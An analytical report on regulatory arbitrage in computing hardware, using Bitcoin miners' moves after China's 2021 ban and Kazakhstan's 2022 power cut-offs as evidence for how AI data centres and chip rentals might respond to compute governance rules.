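# Regulatory arbitrage in compute: how Bitcoin miners and AI data centres respond when rules change, and what follows for compute governance

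## What is regulatory arbitrage in compute, and when does moving pay?

Regulatory arbitrage in compute means placing, moving or renting computing hardware so that less restrictive rules apply. "Compute" means computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. Bitcoin miners and AI companies both use very large amounts of it. Miners have dealt with hostile rules for longer, most famously China's 2021 ban, and their experience is some of the best evidence on how far owners will move hardware to escape a regulator. AI companies now face their own rules on electricity, chip exports and customer identity, but it is an open question how much of the miners' experience applies to them.

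### What the machines do

Bitcoin keeps its transactions in a public record that grows one batch (a "block") at a time. Miners compete to add the next block by searching for a number that, when put through a fixed formula with the block's data, gives a result (a "hash") with certain required properties. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the machines guess. The first miner to find a valid number adds the block and collects newly issued coins plus transaction fees. The puzzle gets harder as more machines join, which keeps the pace at about one block every ten minutes.

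The industry measures capacity by hash rate, the number of guesses made per second. One terahash per second is a trillion guesses per second. Virtually all mining of Bitcoin and similar currencies now runs on ASICs, machines built around a chip that can do only this calculation, according to *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026). Most miners join pools, which combine their hash rate and split the rewards according to each member's contribution.

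A mining farm is a site full of these machines. A machine's earnings depend on its hash rate, the difficulty of the puzzle and the price of Bitcoin, none of which changes when its owner ships it to another country, but its running costs do change. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin mining pushes sustainability agenda* reports a University of Cambridge survey in which electricity made up over 80% of miners' operating expenses, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour.

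An AI data centre holds AI chips, which are high-end processors such as Nvidia's H100. Companies use them to train models, a long calculation over enormous amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users. Because data centres hold several generations of chip, analysts often measure a fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them. It cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A 100-megawatt mining farm would hold roughly 30,000 machines.

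Bitcoin mines and AI data centres both need chips, power, a building, cooling, a network connection and legal permission. A government can act on any of these, for example by cutting off the power, blocking construction or stopping chips at the border.

### Why location matters to governments

Compute governance means governing AI by controlling computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware suits this purpose better than data or algorithms, because a published algorithm can spread easily, while a chip is a physical object that only one user can use at a time. Large clusters are hard to hide, and whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. Inspectors can count chips and look up their performance, and very few companies can make the best ones. A government could use these properties to see who is building what, steer computing power towards some projects and away from others,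 or enforce a rule against a reckless developer. Sastry and colleagues also list evasion and circumvention among the risks of this approach.

The approach also depends on where the hardware is. A state's legal authority is strongest inside its borders. Enforcing its laws on a data centre abroad is difficult, and other states can challenge the attempt. A country with no AI hardware on its soil therefore has little to inspect or switch off. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists the sites from which six large cloud companies rented out computing power in October 2023. The sites were in 39 countries, 30 of which had at least one site with the graphics processors used for AI. The United States and China had almost half of these AI-capable sites. Nine sites offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The count leaves out private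 clusters and the number of chips at each site, and it is now three years old.

A cloud company must obey the laws of both its home country and the country where its data centre stands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the servers are. The Act could apply widely; *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. Different governments can therefore have authority over the place where the machines stand, the company that owns or operates them and the customer who uses them.

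### Four ways to change the rules that apply

The term "regulatory arbitrage" comes from finance. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as exploiting the gap between what a transaction amounts to economically and how the law treats it. In the paper's example, a bank holds a $100 share and must set aside capital that costs it $1. A derivative with the same economic effect carries a charge of only 50 cents, so the bank has a reason to prefer it. In ordinary arbitrage, traders close a price gap by buying the cheap item and selling the expensive one until the prices meet, but a gap created by a rule lasts until somebody changes the rule.

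In compute, a firm can exploit such gaps in four ways.

A company can move machines it already has. In June 2021 BIT Mining, a Chinese company listed in New York, delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan and expected to have them running within days, according to The Block's *Publicly-listed Chinese mining firm has already sent bitcoin miners to Kazakhstan*. By moving its machines, a company can escape rules on operating in a particular place, such as a ban, a local tax or a high regulated power price.

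A firm can also keep its existing machines where they are and build its next site elsewhere. This avoids rules on new construction and new grid connections, as well as the cost of moving equipment. The effect is harder to see because no machines leave. Rules can also attract sites. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied laws that restrict sending personal data abroad and estimated that tightening them slightly raises the number of data centres opening at home, though the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

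Renting moves only the work across the border while the machines stay put, so it escapes rules on delivering chips to a country. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie described such rentals as lawful under the US rules in force in May 2026, six months before a new rule on the subject took effect. Distance is not much of an obstacle for training. Cloud experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues reported that developers could usually send training work to US sites without a significant loss of performance. Services that must answer a user at once, such as voice assistants, work better close to the user.

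The last way is to change the company that owns or uses the machines and leave the machines where they are. This escapes rules that depend on who a company is or where it is headquartered. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists moving corporations across borders, along with tax shelters, as a standard example of regulatory arbitrage.

None of the four requires breaking a law. Diversion does, because it means sending controlled chips to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted. The distinction is not entirely clear, and Partnoy objects to calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". He would ask, among other things, whether the people doing it reasonably believe that the lawmaker meant their transaction to get the gentler treatment. A miner who moves to a country that invites miners easily passes that test, but it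 is harder to pass for a company that rents chips abroad that it is not allowed to import.

### When a move pays

A firm that is thinking about moving its machines can set the gain against the cost:

yearly gain × years remaining > transport + new site + (daily profit × days switched off)

The yearly gain is what the firm saves or earns by being under the new rules. The years remaining run until the machine's working life ends or the new place changes its rules, whichever comes first.

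ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer S19 Pro (110Th/s)* lists the Antminer S19 Pro, a mining machine from May 2020, at 3.25 kilowatts. Running all year, it uses 3.25 × 8,760 = 28,470 kilowatt-hours. If moving cuts the price of power by $0.03 per kilowatt-hour, the owner saves about $854 a year on each machine. Three cents is a big discount for a miner, two thirds of the median price in the Cambridge survey.

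Prices from the time of the Chinese ban give a rough idea of the other side. A single new machine could cost about $12,000, according to Ostroff and Yu (2021), in *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in 'Great Mining Migration'*, so cheaper power alone would take 14 years to pay for one. Large buyers got better terms. The mining company Bit Digital ordered 10,000 machines that October for at most $65 million, or $6,500 each, as CoinDesk (2022) reported. An owner who already has the machine has paid that price and can ignore it. The move itself is what costs money:

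| Item, per machine | Amount | How it is worked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air freight, China to Maryland | $142 | 15.2 kg at $9.37 per kg |
| US tariff on machines from China | $1,625 | 25% of $6,500 |
| Profit lost in 30 days switched off | $801 | 30 days at $26.70 |
| Total before any spending on a site | $2,568 | |

The freight rate comes from an advertisement that CoinDesk (2021) reported, the tariff from Ostroff and Yu, and the daily profit from an estimate in Feng's *Chinese bitcoin miner exodus faces hurdles as equipment remains stuck*. The 30 days are an assumption, and customs might value a used machine lower than a new one. On these figures, moving to the United States costs three years of savings, excluding the cost of a site. Without the tariff, it costs $943, or 13 months of savings.

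Freight is by far the smallest cost, equal to about two months of savings on power. Downtime costs much more. At $26.70 a day, 32 idle days cancel a full year's saving, and many operators needed more than 30 days to restart. Bit Digital had all its machines in North America by November 2021, but CoinDesk reported that only 10,462 of its 27,744 Bitcoin machines were running in mid-March 2022, because finding electricity and preparing buildings took so long. A machine idle from the end of November until then had forgone about $2,800, more than three years of the saving in this example.

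Under a ban, a machine earns nothing where it is, so the gain from moving is its whole profit, about $9,700 a year at the same daily figure. The days it spends idle during the move no longer count as a loss, because it would be idle anyway. Freight and tariff together equal 66 days of that profit. A difference in power prices may therefore leave most miners where they are, while a ban sends them abroad in large numbers.

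The owner can also sell. Feng reported that smaller operators sold what they could and bought new equipment abroad, while the largest found it nearly impossible to sell everything. A ban makes selling harder because everyone sells at once. Second-hand machines flooded the Chinese market after the shutdown orders, according to The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders*. The machine's age also matters. By June 2026, Kryptex's *Bitmain Antminer S19 Pro 110Th* page listed the 2020 model at $750, less than the $854 annual saving. At that price, an owner might as well leave the old machine behind and buy another at the destination, if a machine that old is still worth running.

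Climate also affects a miner's return, as well as the price of electricity. Komaromi and colleagues model the expected return as the price of Bitcoin minus the cost of electricity, divided by the price of the machine. Hot places have higher electricity costs in this model because the machines need more cooling. They tested the model on shipments of mining hardware to 45 countries between 2019 and early 2023. Swings in the prices of Bitcoin and machines drove the timing of import surges, while climate and electricity prices helped to explain which countries had them. The difference between a hot country and a cool one had about twice the effect of the difference between expensive and cheap electricity, although the estimate for electricity prices is statistically weak.

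A firm that wants a country's rules must also take its power grid, workforce and politics. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, counts this bundling of laws with resources among the main constraints on regulatory arbitrage. Miners leaving China, for example, struggled to find cheap power and a friendly local government in the same place.

### Footloose industries

Economists studied a version of this problem long before Bitcoin. The "pollution haven" hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with lax ones, but many studies found little evidence of this. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) proposed that averages across industries hid the effect, because only some industries are "footloose", meaning they can move easily.

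"Footloose and Pollution-Free" measures how net imports responded to rising pollution-control costs in 382 US manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. Rising imports would suggest that production was shifting abroad. Across all industries, a 10% rise in those costs went with only a 0.4% rise in net imports, an elasticity of about 0.04. The paper then adds three measures of how hard an industry is to move: the cost of shipping its product, the money sunk in its buildings, and how strongly its firms cluster together. The elasticity was 0.32 for the most mobile industries and 0.04 for the least mobile. Sunk building costs explained most of the difference, and they were the only measure that remained statistically significant when all three were in the same regression. The dirtiest industries were also among the least mobile, which helps explain why earlier researchers had missed the pattern.

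Ederington and colleagues write that the intuition applies to any regulatory change, but they tested it only on environmental costs, and they measured trade flows rather than factory relocations. Their reasoning also implies that a firm with a lot of money invested in its buildings will not move for an advantage it expects to be temporary, while a firm with little invested may move even for a short-lived one.

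Mining companies that relocate have to find or build new powered buildings, even though mining otherwise looks like an extreme case of a footloose industry. Its product costs nothing to ship, and its main asset is a machine that weighs about 15 kilograms and can cross an ocean in days. The head of one large American mining company told Ostroff and Yu that the move out of China was like General Motors closing a plant and building another somewhere else, and Bit Digital's idle machines suggest that he had a point. The site is likely to matter even more for AI hardware. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats power, cooling, network delay and reliability as limits on moving compute at all.

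## What happened to Bitcoin mining when China banned it?

China shut down Bitcoin mining in stages during 2021. Provinces closed their mines one after another in the spring, and by the time the national government banned all dealings in digital assets in September, hardly anyone in China was still mining openly. The Bitcoin network lost between 40% and 50% of its hash rate and took about six months to recover it. The location of the recovered hash rate is harder to establish, because the best data come from internet addresses, which miners could disguise.

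### The closures

Chinese miners were already used to moving, mostly within China. Every year they took machines from Xinjiang, which runs mainly on coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there is plentiful and cheap. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, measured this migration with data from mining pools. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese hash rate rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

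Inner Mongolia banned mining in March 2021, according to Bit Digital's *Prospectus*, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2022. On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, and local governments responded with their own measures. Xinjiang began sending shutdown notices the same month. Sichuan's planning and energy authorities announced on 18 June that they would investigate and close mines, fDi Intelligence reported. According to The Block, they first targeted 26 sites, and miners had until 25 June to comply. On 24 September, China banned all transactions in digital assets.

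The authorities could enforce these orders by cutting off electricity. BIT Mining, the company that sent machines to Kazakhstan that June, had its Sichuan sites shut down when the local government ordered a power cut, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin miner BIT Mining raises $50 million to move overseas*. A few companies had expected the crackdown, but Ostroff and Yu found that the May announcement surprised others.

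### The network's fall and recovery

Most accounts of the ban rely on a map of mining by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge's business school. It recorded these shares of the world's hash rate:

| | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.11% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.84% |
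| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.22% |

China's share was falling long before the ban, and the United States and Kazakhstan were already gaining, so the ban cannot explain all of their growth. A country's share can also fall while its hash rate rises, if the rest of the network grows faster. This happened in Kazakhstan between August and January, when its hash rate rose from about 22 to 24.79 exahashes per second (EH/s).

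The network's total hash rate is firmer evidence. Analysts calculate it from how quickly new blocks appear and how hard the mining puzzle is, so they don't need to know where the machines are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) put the fall at 38% in June 2021. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a fall of 51% from the peak in mid-May to the lowest point that followed. China's share in April was 46%, between these two figures, so most Chinese machines must have stopped for a time.

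Bitcoin's hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December, about six months later, it had almost returned to its level before the ban, at 193.64 EH/s. In February 2022, about eight months after the low, it set a new record of 248.11 EH/s.

### Was China's zero real?

A pool can see each member's internet address. Four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) gave Cambridge data on their members' locations, added up by area. Rauchs estimated in July 2021 that these pools had about 37% of the network's hash rate. Cambridge nevertheless used their members to estimate the location of the whole network, so a change in who used the four pools could look like a change in where mining took place. BTC.com, for example, belonged to BIT Mining, and in October 2021 it announced it would stop serving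 customers in China.

Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or proxy server, so that the pool sees that server's address instead of theirs. The map for August 2021 put 4.68% of the world's hash rate in Ireland and 4.48% in Germany, but Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining had grown in either country and attributed the figures to rerouted connections.

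China's recorded hash rate was zero in July and August. In September it jumped to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought many had more likely kept operating secretly behind foreign proxies, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

The recorded hash rates support this explanation. The American figures for August (42.74 EH/s, or 35.4%) imply a network of about 120.7 EH/s, all of it recorded outside China. The Chinese figures for September imply a network of about 136.7 EH/s, of which 106.2 EH/s was outside China. Recorded hash rate outside China therefore fell by 14.5 EH/s in a month when the whole network was growing and Kazakhstan was still adding capacity. The most likely reason is that a good part of the hash rate recorded abroad in August was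 in China. Ireland and Germany together had only about 11 EH/s in August, too little to account for the whole drop, so August's figures for some other countries, possibly including the United States, were probably too high. Russia's recorded hash rate fell from 13.56 to 8.74 EH/s between August and January. The centre suggested political risk as one reason, but Chinese miners changing their proxies would have had the same effect.

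The distortion should be smaller in calmer times, because a distant proxy slows the connection, and a miner whose block reaches the network late may lose the reward. The centre therefore expects miners who hide their location to choose a proxy close to home, often in their own country.

By January 2022 China's share of the network implied about 40 EH/s. Before the ban it had about 70 EH/s, if it held 46% of a network of around 150 EH/s, the size that the American figures imply for January 2021. By this rough estimate, capacity in China was still at least half its earlier level seven months after the shutdown, though some of the machines may have been new. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance listed off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways these miners avoided notice.

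The map is a poor guide to what happened next. Its latest data were still from January 2022 when *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) estimated where the world's miners were, so the paper assumed that China had 15% of mining from February 2022 onwards. Cambridge's 2025 survey of miners has a different weakness, because people who mine illegally have good reason not to answer a questionnaire.

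### Two companies that left

Bit Digital and BIT Mining were both listed in New York, so they had to tell investors what became of their machines. Using a proxy server to hide a miner's location would not distort these company accounts.

Bit Digital was better prepared than most miners, because it had begun moving machines to North America in October 2020, eight months before Sichuan's order. But on 30 April 2021, 19,060 of its 43,606 machines were still in Sichuan and 12,830 were in Xinjiang. Three weeks later it had no machines running in Xinjiang. It stopped mining in Sichuan on 21 June, four days before the deadline.

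At the end of June, Bit Digital (2021) reported, it owned 32,500 machines. Of these, 8,516 were in place in the United States and Canada, 14,500 were on their way to American sites or waiting for installation, and 9,484 were still in China. The last machines left China by the end of September. The company's income fell much faster than its machines travelled:

| Quarter of 2021 | Bitcoin earned | State of the move |
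| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,013.4 | Most machines still in China |
| Second | 562.9 | 14,500 machines shipped; mining in China stops |
| Third | 248.4 | Last machines leave China |
| Fourth | 240.6 | Last shipments arrive |

Bit Digital earned 2,065 bitcoin in 2021, compared with the roughly 4,050 it would have earned at its first-quarter pace. Bit Digital (2022) reported mining revenue of $96.1 million, or about $46,500 per coin, which puts the shortfall at roughly $92 million. This overstates the cost of the move, because the company also sold a large part of its fleet and saved on electricity while machines were idle. Its revenue still more than quadrupled from 2020, mainly because the price of Bitcoin rose so much.

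Over the year the company sold 15,808 machines and abandoned another 1,779, having judged some unfit for a long journey and others not worth keeping. The 11,608 sold in the second quarter brought in $5.4 million, about $465 each. Buyers could have used the machines abroad or run them secretly in China, so a company could leave the country completely while many of its old machines stayed.

Most of the machines that did cross the Pacific then waited for power and buildings, because Bit Digital owned no sites and the hosting companies it rented from were late. According to Bit Digital, three hosts had agreed to supply a total of 203 megawatts but had delivered only about 35 by mid-March 2022. One of the three could not go ahead with a planned 100-megawatt site in upstate New York. A fourth host had to close its Alberta site because of a permit dispute. Bit Digital also risked another shutdown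 in New York, where its contracts allowed either side to withdraw if the state passed a law that closed mining centres.

Only 7,710 of Bit Digital's 27,744 Bitcoin machines were running at the end of 2021, fewer than it had in place in North America six months earlier. It hoped to have them all running in the second half of 2022. Bit Digital (2023) reported that 1.23 of its 2.6 EH/s was active at the end of 2022. By then the price of Bitcoin had fallen by more than half, and the company was choosing to leave some older machines off.

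BIT Mining had more to lose in China because it owned buildings there. Through a subsidiary, it had three sites in Sichuan, two of them already running, and the closed facilities reportedly had a capacity of 400 megawatts. BIT Mining (2021) reported that its data-centre revenue fell by $11.4 million from the second quarter to the third. It wrote off $9.8 million in the third quarter and $9.3 million in the fourth, mainly because the Sichuan sites were closed and demolished. These losses fit the finding by Ederington and colleagues that money sunk in buildings holds an industry in place, although under a ban the owner loses that money whether it leaves or stays.

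BIT Mining raised $50 million in July 2021 to build and buy abroad. By the end of that month it had deployed 3,819 machines in Kazakhstan and bought another 2,500 for about $6.6 million, according to CoinDesk's *BIT Mining Buys 2,500 More Mining Machines for Kazakhstan Data Center* (2021). If the 3,819 machines were like the first batch, they had a capacity of about 217 petahashes per second (PH/s, a thousandth of an EH/s). But in November it reported only 109.4 PH/s in operation there. Either many of the "deployed" machines had been delivered but were not yet running, or many had since stopped.

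| BIT Mining's Bitcoin machines | Capacity running, November 2021 | Capacity running, February 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 119.7 of 507.3 PH/s | 378.5 of 532.7 PH/s |
| Kazakhstan | 109.4 of 292.7 PH/s | 135.3 of 292.7 PH/s |
| Total | 29% | 62% |

The American machines restarted faster. BIT Mining had bought a majority stake in a site in Ohio, where 43 megawatts were in operation by February. It gave up its plan for a data centre in Kazakhstan because the power supply was unstable (BIT Mining, 2022). Before moving, it had also sold older machines with a combined capacity of 610.7 PH/s, equal to three quarters of the capacity it kept.

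The network had almost recovered by 21 December 2021. Ten days later, Bit Digital had 28% of its machines running, and BIT Mining was operating at somewhere between 29% and 62% of its capacity. Two companies are a small sample, and others may have moved faster, but the recovery evidently did not depend on the miners who had left China getting their machines running again.

### Who fills the gap

Bitcoin's reward system explains how the network could recover after the ban. The network issues the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. If 38% of the hash rate disappears, each remaining machine's share of the reward rises by 61% (1/0.62 ≈ 1.61) once the puzzle's difficulty has adjusted. Anyone with a machine and somewhere to plug it in can compete for that extra income. Ibañez and colleagues argue that the hash rate should return to its old level after a ban, provided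 that the ban does not permanently change the price of Bitcoin. They add that a shortage of new machines could delay the recovery, but that miners can move their idle machines out of the banning country.

Displacement is the part of an activity that continues elsewhere after a rule suppresses it in one place. It can happen without any machine crossing a border. For example, an American company with newly made machines could earn the income that a closed mine in Sichuan used to earn.

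Ibañez and colleagues built this reasoning into a model of what would happen to carbon emissions if a single country banned mining. They updated Cambridge's map with public information about individual mines and estimated the network's electricity use at 148 terawatt-hours a year. They then set the banning country's hash rate to zero and shared it out among all other countries in proportion to what each already had. The calculation amounts to

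change in emissions = E × s × (c_elsewhere − c_banned)

where E is the network's yearly electricity use, s is the banning country's share of it, and the two values of c are the average emissions per unit of electricity for miners elsewhere and in the banning country. A ban raises global emissions if the country's power is cleaner than the average elsewhere.

In the model, a ban in Canada adds 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 5.6% of the network's emissions, while a ban in Kazakhstan removes 3.4 million tonnes, or 7.6%. A ban in China removes 2.1 million tonnes, but the effect varies by province. A ban in coal-burning Xinjiang alone cuts emissions by 3.1 million tonnes, while one in Sichuan, which has hydropower, raises them by 1.7 million. Ibañez and colleagues also modelled a ban that suppresses only half of a country's mining, with the rest going underground, and this roughly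 halves every result.

The model cannot show that displacement happens, since it assumes that all the suppressed hash rate reappears abroad. It shows what displacement would do to emissions. Its rule about destinations can, however, be tested on the Chinese ban. Removing China from the April 2021 map and scaling up the other countries gives a prediction to set beside the later figures:

| | Predicted share | Recorded, August 2021 | Recorded, January 2022, leaving out China |
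| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 31% | 35% | 48% |
| Kazakhstan | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Russia | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| Iran | 9% | 3% | 0.2% |

The rule is fairly close for the three largest destinations in August, although that month's data are the least reliable because of concealment. By January it is badly wrong about Russia, Iran and the United States, which had 50% more mining than predicted. Miners chose among countries rather than spreading out in proportion to the mining already there.

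Where miners move after a ban can determine whether it raises or lowers emissions. In an earlier forecast that Ibañez and colleagues discuss, a Chinese ban cut emissions by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining elsewhere, but raised them by 4.4% if miners moved wherever energy prices and shipping costs made relocation most profitable. Ibañez and colleagues prefer the proportional rule because existing locations reflect factors missing from a cost model, such as regulation and skilled labour. They also note that mining machines last only two to five years, so the cost of shipping current machines soon stops mattering.

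Their timing is also too optimistic. They allow two months for relocation and treat it as one month of complete suppression, a one-off saving in emissions. The network actually took about six months to recover. If it recovered at a steady rate, the saving would be about three times as large.

Ju and colleagues studied whether Bitcoin mining became more concentrated after the ban. They compared Bitcoin with Ethereum, another cryptocurrency that depended on mining at the time. The ban applied to both, but Ethereum's miners mostly used graphics processors, which they could resell or put to other work, while Bitcoin's miners used ASICs. The researchers subtracted the change in Ethereum after the ban from the change in Bitcoin, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. They used daily counts of the blocks each producer added from July 2020 to March 2022.

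Their main measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is one producer's share of the day's blocks. A network with entropy H is as spread out as one with 2^H equal producers. Bitcoin's entropy was 3.688 bits before the ban, equivalent to about 13 equal producers. Relative to Ethereum's, it fell by 0.209 bits, which would leave about 11. The number of producers actually rose by about five, but the new ones were small, and block production became more concentrated overall. The effect lasted for more than six months.

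Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to hardware: owners of ASICs had to ship them or lose them, and only the larger companies could afford the interruption. But Bitcoin's hash rate also fell further, by 51.1% from peak to trough compared with 25.8% for Ethereum, so Bitcoin might have become more concentrated simply because it lost more machines. When Ju and colleagues added these two percentages to the regression as a control, the estimated effect barely changed, from −0.209 to −0.201.

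That control cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison has only two currencies, and the control has one fixed value for Bitcoin after the ban and one for Ethereum, so it adds no information beyond the difference between the two currencies that the study is trying to explain. Including it only splits the original estimate into two parts, as the published coefficients confirm: −0.201 + (0.511 − 0.258) × (−0.032) = −0.209, the estimate without the control. Ju and colleagues also checked their measure against monthly hash rates by country, but they had to use Bitcoin's figures for both currencies.

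The study provides little evidence about where mining took place. Its producers include mining pools, whose members can be anywhere, so the data would not change if a pool's Chinese members all moved to Texas and stayed in the pool. The breakup of a Chinese pool would also change the data even if no machines moved. The estimate that China had 75% of Bitcoin's hash rate before the ban also matches Cambridge's figure for September 2019, rather than its figure of 46% for April 2021. The study can still show that the ban disrupted the business of mining for at least half a year, even as the total hash rate recovered.

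For comparison, Ju and colleagues looked at Solana, a cryptocurrency whose operators put up coins as a deposit and need no mining machines. In November 2022 the German cloud company Hetzner shut down the Solana operators on its servers, who held about a fifth of the deposited coins. Solana's entropy recovered in about 49 days. The shutdown disrupted Solana less than China's ban disrupted Bitcoin, and Solana's operators had no hardware to ship and could restart on another company's servers within hours.

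## Why did miners leave Kazakhstan, and why did so many settle in Texas?

Kazakhstan and Texas both took in mining machines from China in 2021, and both ran short of electricity at times. Kazakhstan's grid operator cut its miners off, while Texas paid its miners to stop. Miners left Kazakhstan mainly because they could not get power, and the first left before the government raised their taxes or required licences. It is less clear why miners chose Texas. The state stands out for its power market, which lets miners resell their electricity. The usual explanation is lenient rules, but Texas had only about a ninth of American mining at the end of 2021.

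### How Kazakhstan ran out of power

Kazakhstan had spare electricity because it had plenty of coal and much of its Soviet-era industry had closed. Miners began arriving in 2017 and found cheap power and empty industrial buildings, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023). Astana Hub, a government technology park, offered generous tax breaks to technology companies, including data centres. About 100 mining-related businesses registered with it and imported transformers, cables and mining machines duty-free. The government had wanted jobs and high-tech exports, but the mining warehouses employed few people. The head of Astana Hub said nobody there had foreseen the problem.

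Kazakhstan got little of the income from mining. Companies such as Enegix, which built a 150-megawatt mine in the coal town of Ekibastuz, mostly hosted machines for foreign owners, whose coins went to accounts abroad. "We practically do not see financial returns," President Tokayev complained in November 2021 (McGregor 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*).

By 2021 legally registered miners in Kazakhstan were using more than 600 megawatts. Illegal or "grey" miners hid their machines inside other businesses, some of which received subsidised electricity. A minister later said the grey miners' use had peaked at over 1,000 megawatts, more than 5% of the country's available generating capacity.

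The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map offers a rough check on these figures. It put Kazakhstan's peak hash rate, in October 2021, at 27.31 EH/s. Reaching that rate with only S19 Pros would have taken about 248,000 machines and 807 megawatts. The official figures add up to about 1,600 megawatts, which implies machines half as efficient as the S19 Pro. That is believable, because many of the machines were old. The first 320 that BIT Mining sent had a combined capacity of 18.2 PH/s, according to CoinDesk's *Chinese Bitcoin Mining Company Delivers First Machines to Kazakhstan* (2021), or about 57 terahashes per second each, roughly half the S19 Pro's rate. But both power totals could be wrong by hundreds of megawatts.

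Electricity demand in Kazakhstan normally grew by 1% to 2% a year, but the deputy energy minister said that mining had pushed it up by 8% in 2021. Peak demand rose by roughly 1,500 megawatts in the first nine months of the year, according to *It's a mess* (2022). Rolling blackouts began in July.

Mining was one of several causes of the power shortages. The state grid operator, KEGOC, blamed them on more than 1,000 megawatts of mining and a growing number of emergencies at power plants, Forkast reported. Failures at three plants had removed over 1,000 megawatts of supply, about as much as KEGOC said the miners were using. The grid also struggled to carry power from the north, where most of the coal plants are, to the south. Legal miners complained that the government was making them scapegoats for a neglected grid and for the grey miners. They were partly right, but the grid would have coped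 much better with the plant failures if there had been 1,600 fewer megawatts of mining.

### Which came first, the rules or the departures?

| Date | What the authorities did, or what went wrong | Who left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Rolling blackouts begin | |
| October 2021 | Power rationing for some miners | |
| 24 November 2021 | | Xive announces the closure of its southern farm |
| 2 December 2021 | | BitFuFu says it is abandoning its machines |
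| 1 January 2022 | Surcharge on miners' electricity | |
| 5 January 2022 | Internet shutdown | |
| Mid-January 2022 | | About nine companies start moving equipment |
| 24 January 2022 | KEGOC cuts off miners | |
| February 2022 | Raids on illegal mines | BIT Mining cancels its planned data centre |
| March–April 2022 | Loss of tax breaks, demands for back taxes | |
| 1 April 2023 | Licensing law takes effect | |

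The first departures, by the local company Xive and the Chinese company BitFuFu, came after weeks of rationing and before the surcharge. Xive's co-founder said the south of the country no longer had the electricity for mining. On 9 December an investor told Bloomberg, in *Bitcoin Miners Who Flocked to Kazakhstan Now See ‘Zero Potential’* (2021), that there was "zero potential" for mining in Kazakhstan at the time. Neither the surcharge nor the licensing law can have caused these departures, unless the miners anticipated those measures.

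The surcharge was also small. From 1 January 2022, registered miners paid an extra 1 tenge, about 0.2 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. An S19 Pro running all year would incur 28,470 tenge, or about $57. At the 2021 profit of $26.70 a day, the machine earned that much in just over two days. A power cut cost the owner the full $26.70 for each day it lasted.

In early January, protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan, the government declared a state of emergency, and the largest telecoms company shut off the internet, apparently on the president's orders. The shutdown was unrelated to mining, but a mine needs a connection to receive new blocks and submit its results, even though it sends very little data. Bitcoin's hash rate fell sharply within hours, and Fortune (2022) pointed out that the drop gave at least a rough idea of how much mining Kazakhstan had.

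KEGOC then cut off the miners' power from 24 to 31 January, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*, but a blackout still hit parts of the country a day after the cut-off began. About nine companies had started moving their equipment the week before, the head of an industry association said in Forkast's *Crypto mining’s Great Migration continues*. Miners expected the cut-off to be temporary, but most of them never got back onto the domestic grid.

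Cambridge's map shows little effect from these events, with Kazakhstan's hash rate falling only 9% between October and January, to 24.79 EH/s. Eight days without power would alone have cut a monthly average by 26%, and the internet shutdown should have cut it further. Grey miners may have kept their power, since KEGOC would have struggled to disconnect mines it did not know about, but they needed the internet too. The monthly map is probably too coarse to show outages of a few days, and it is a poor guide to which event drove miners out.

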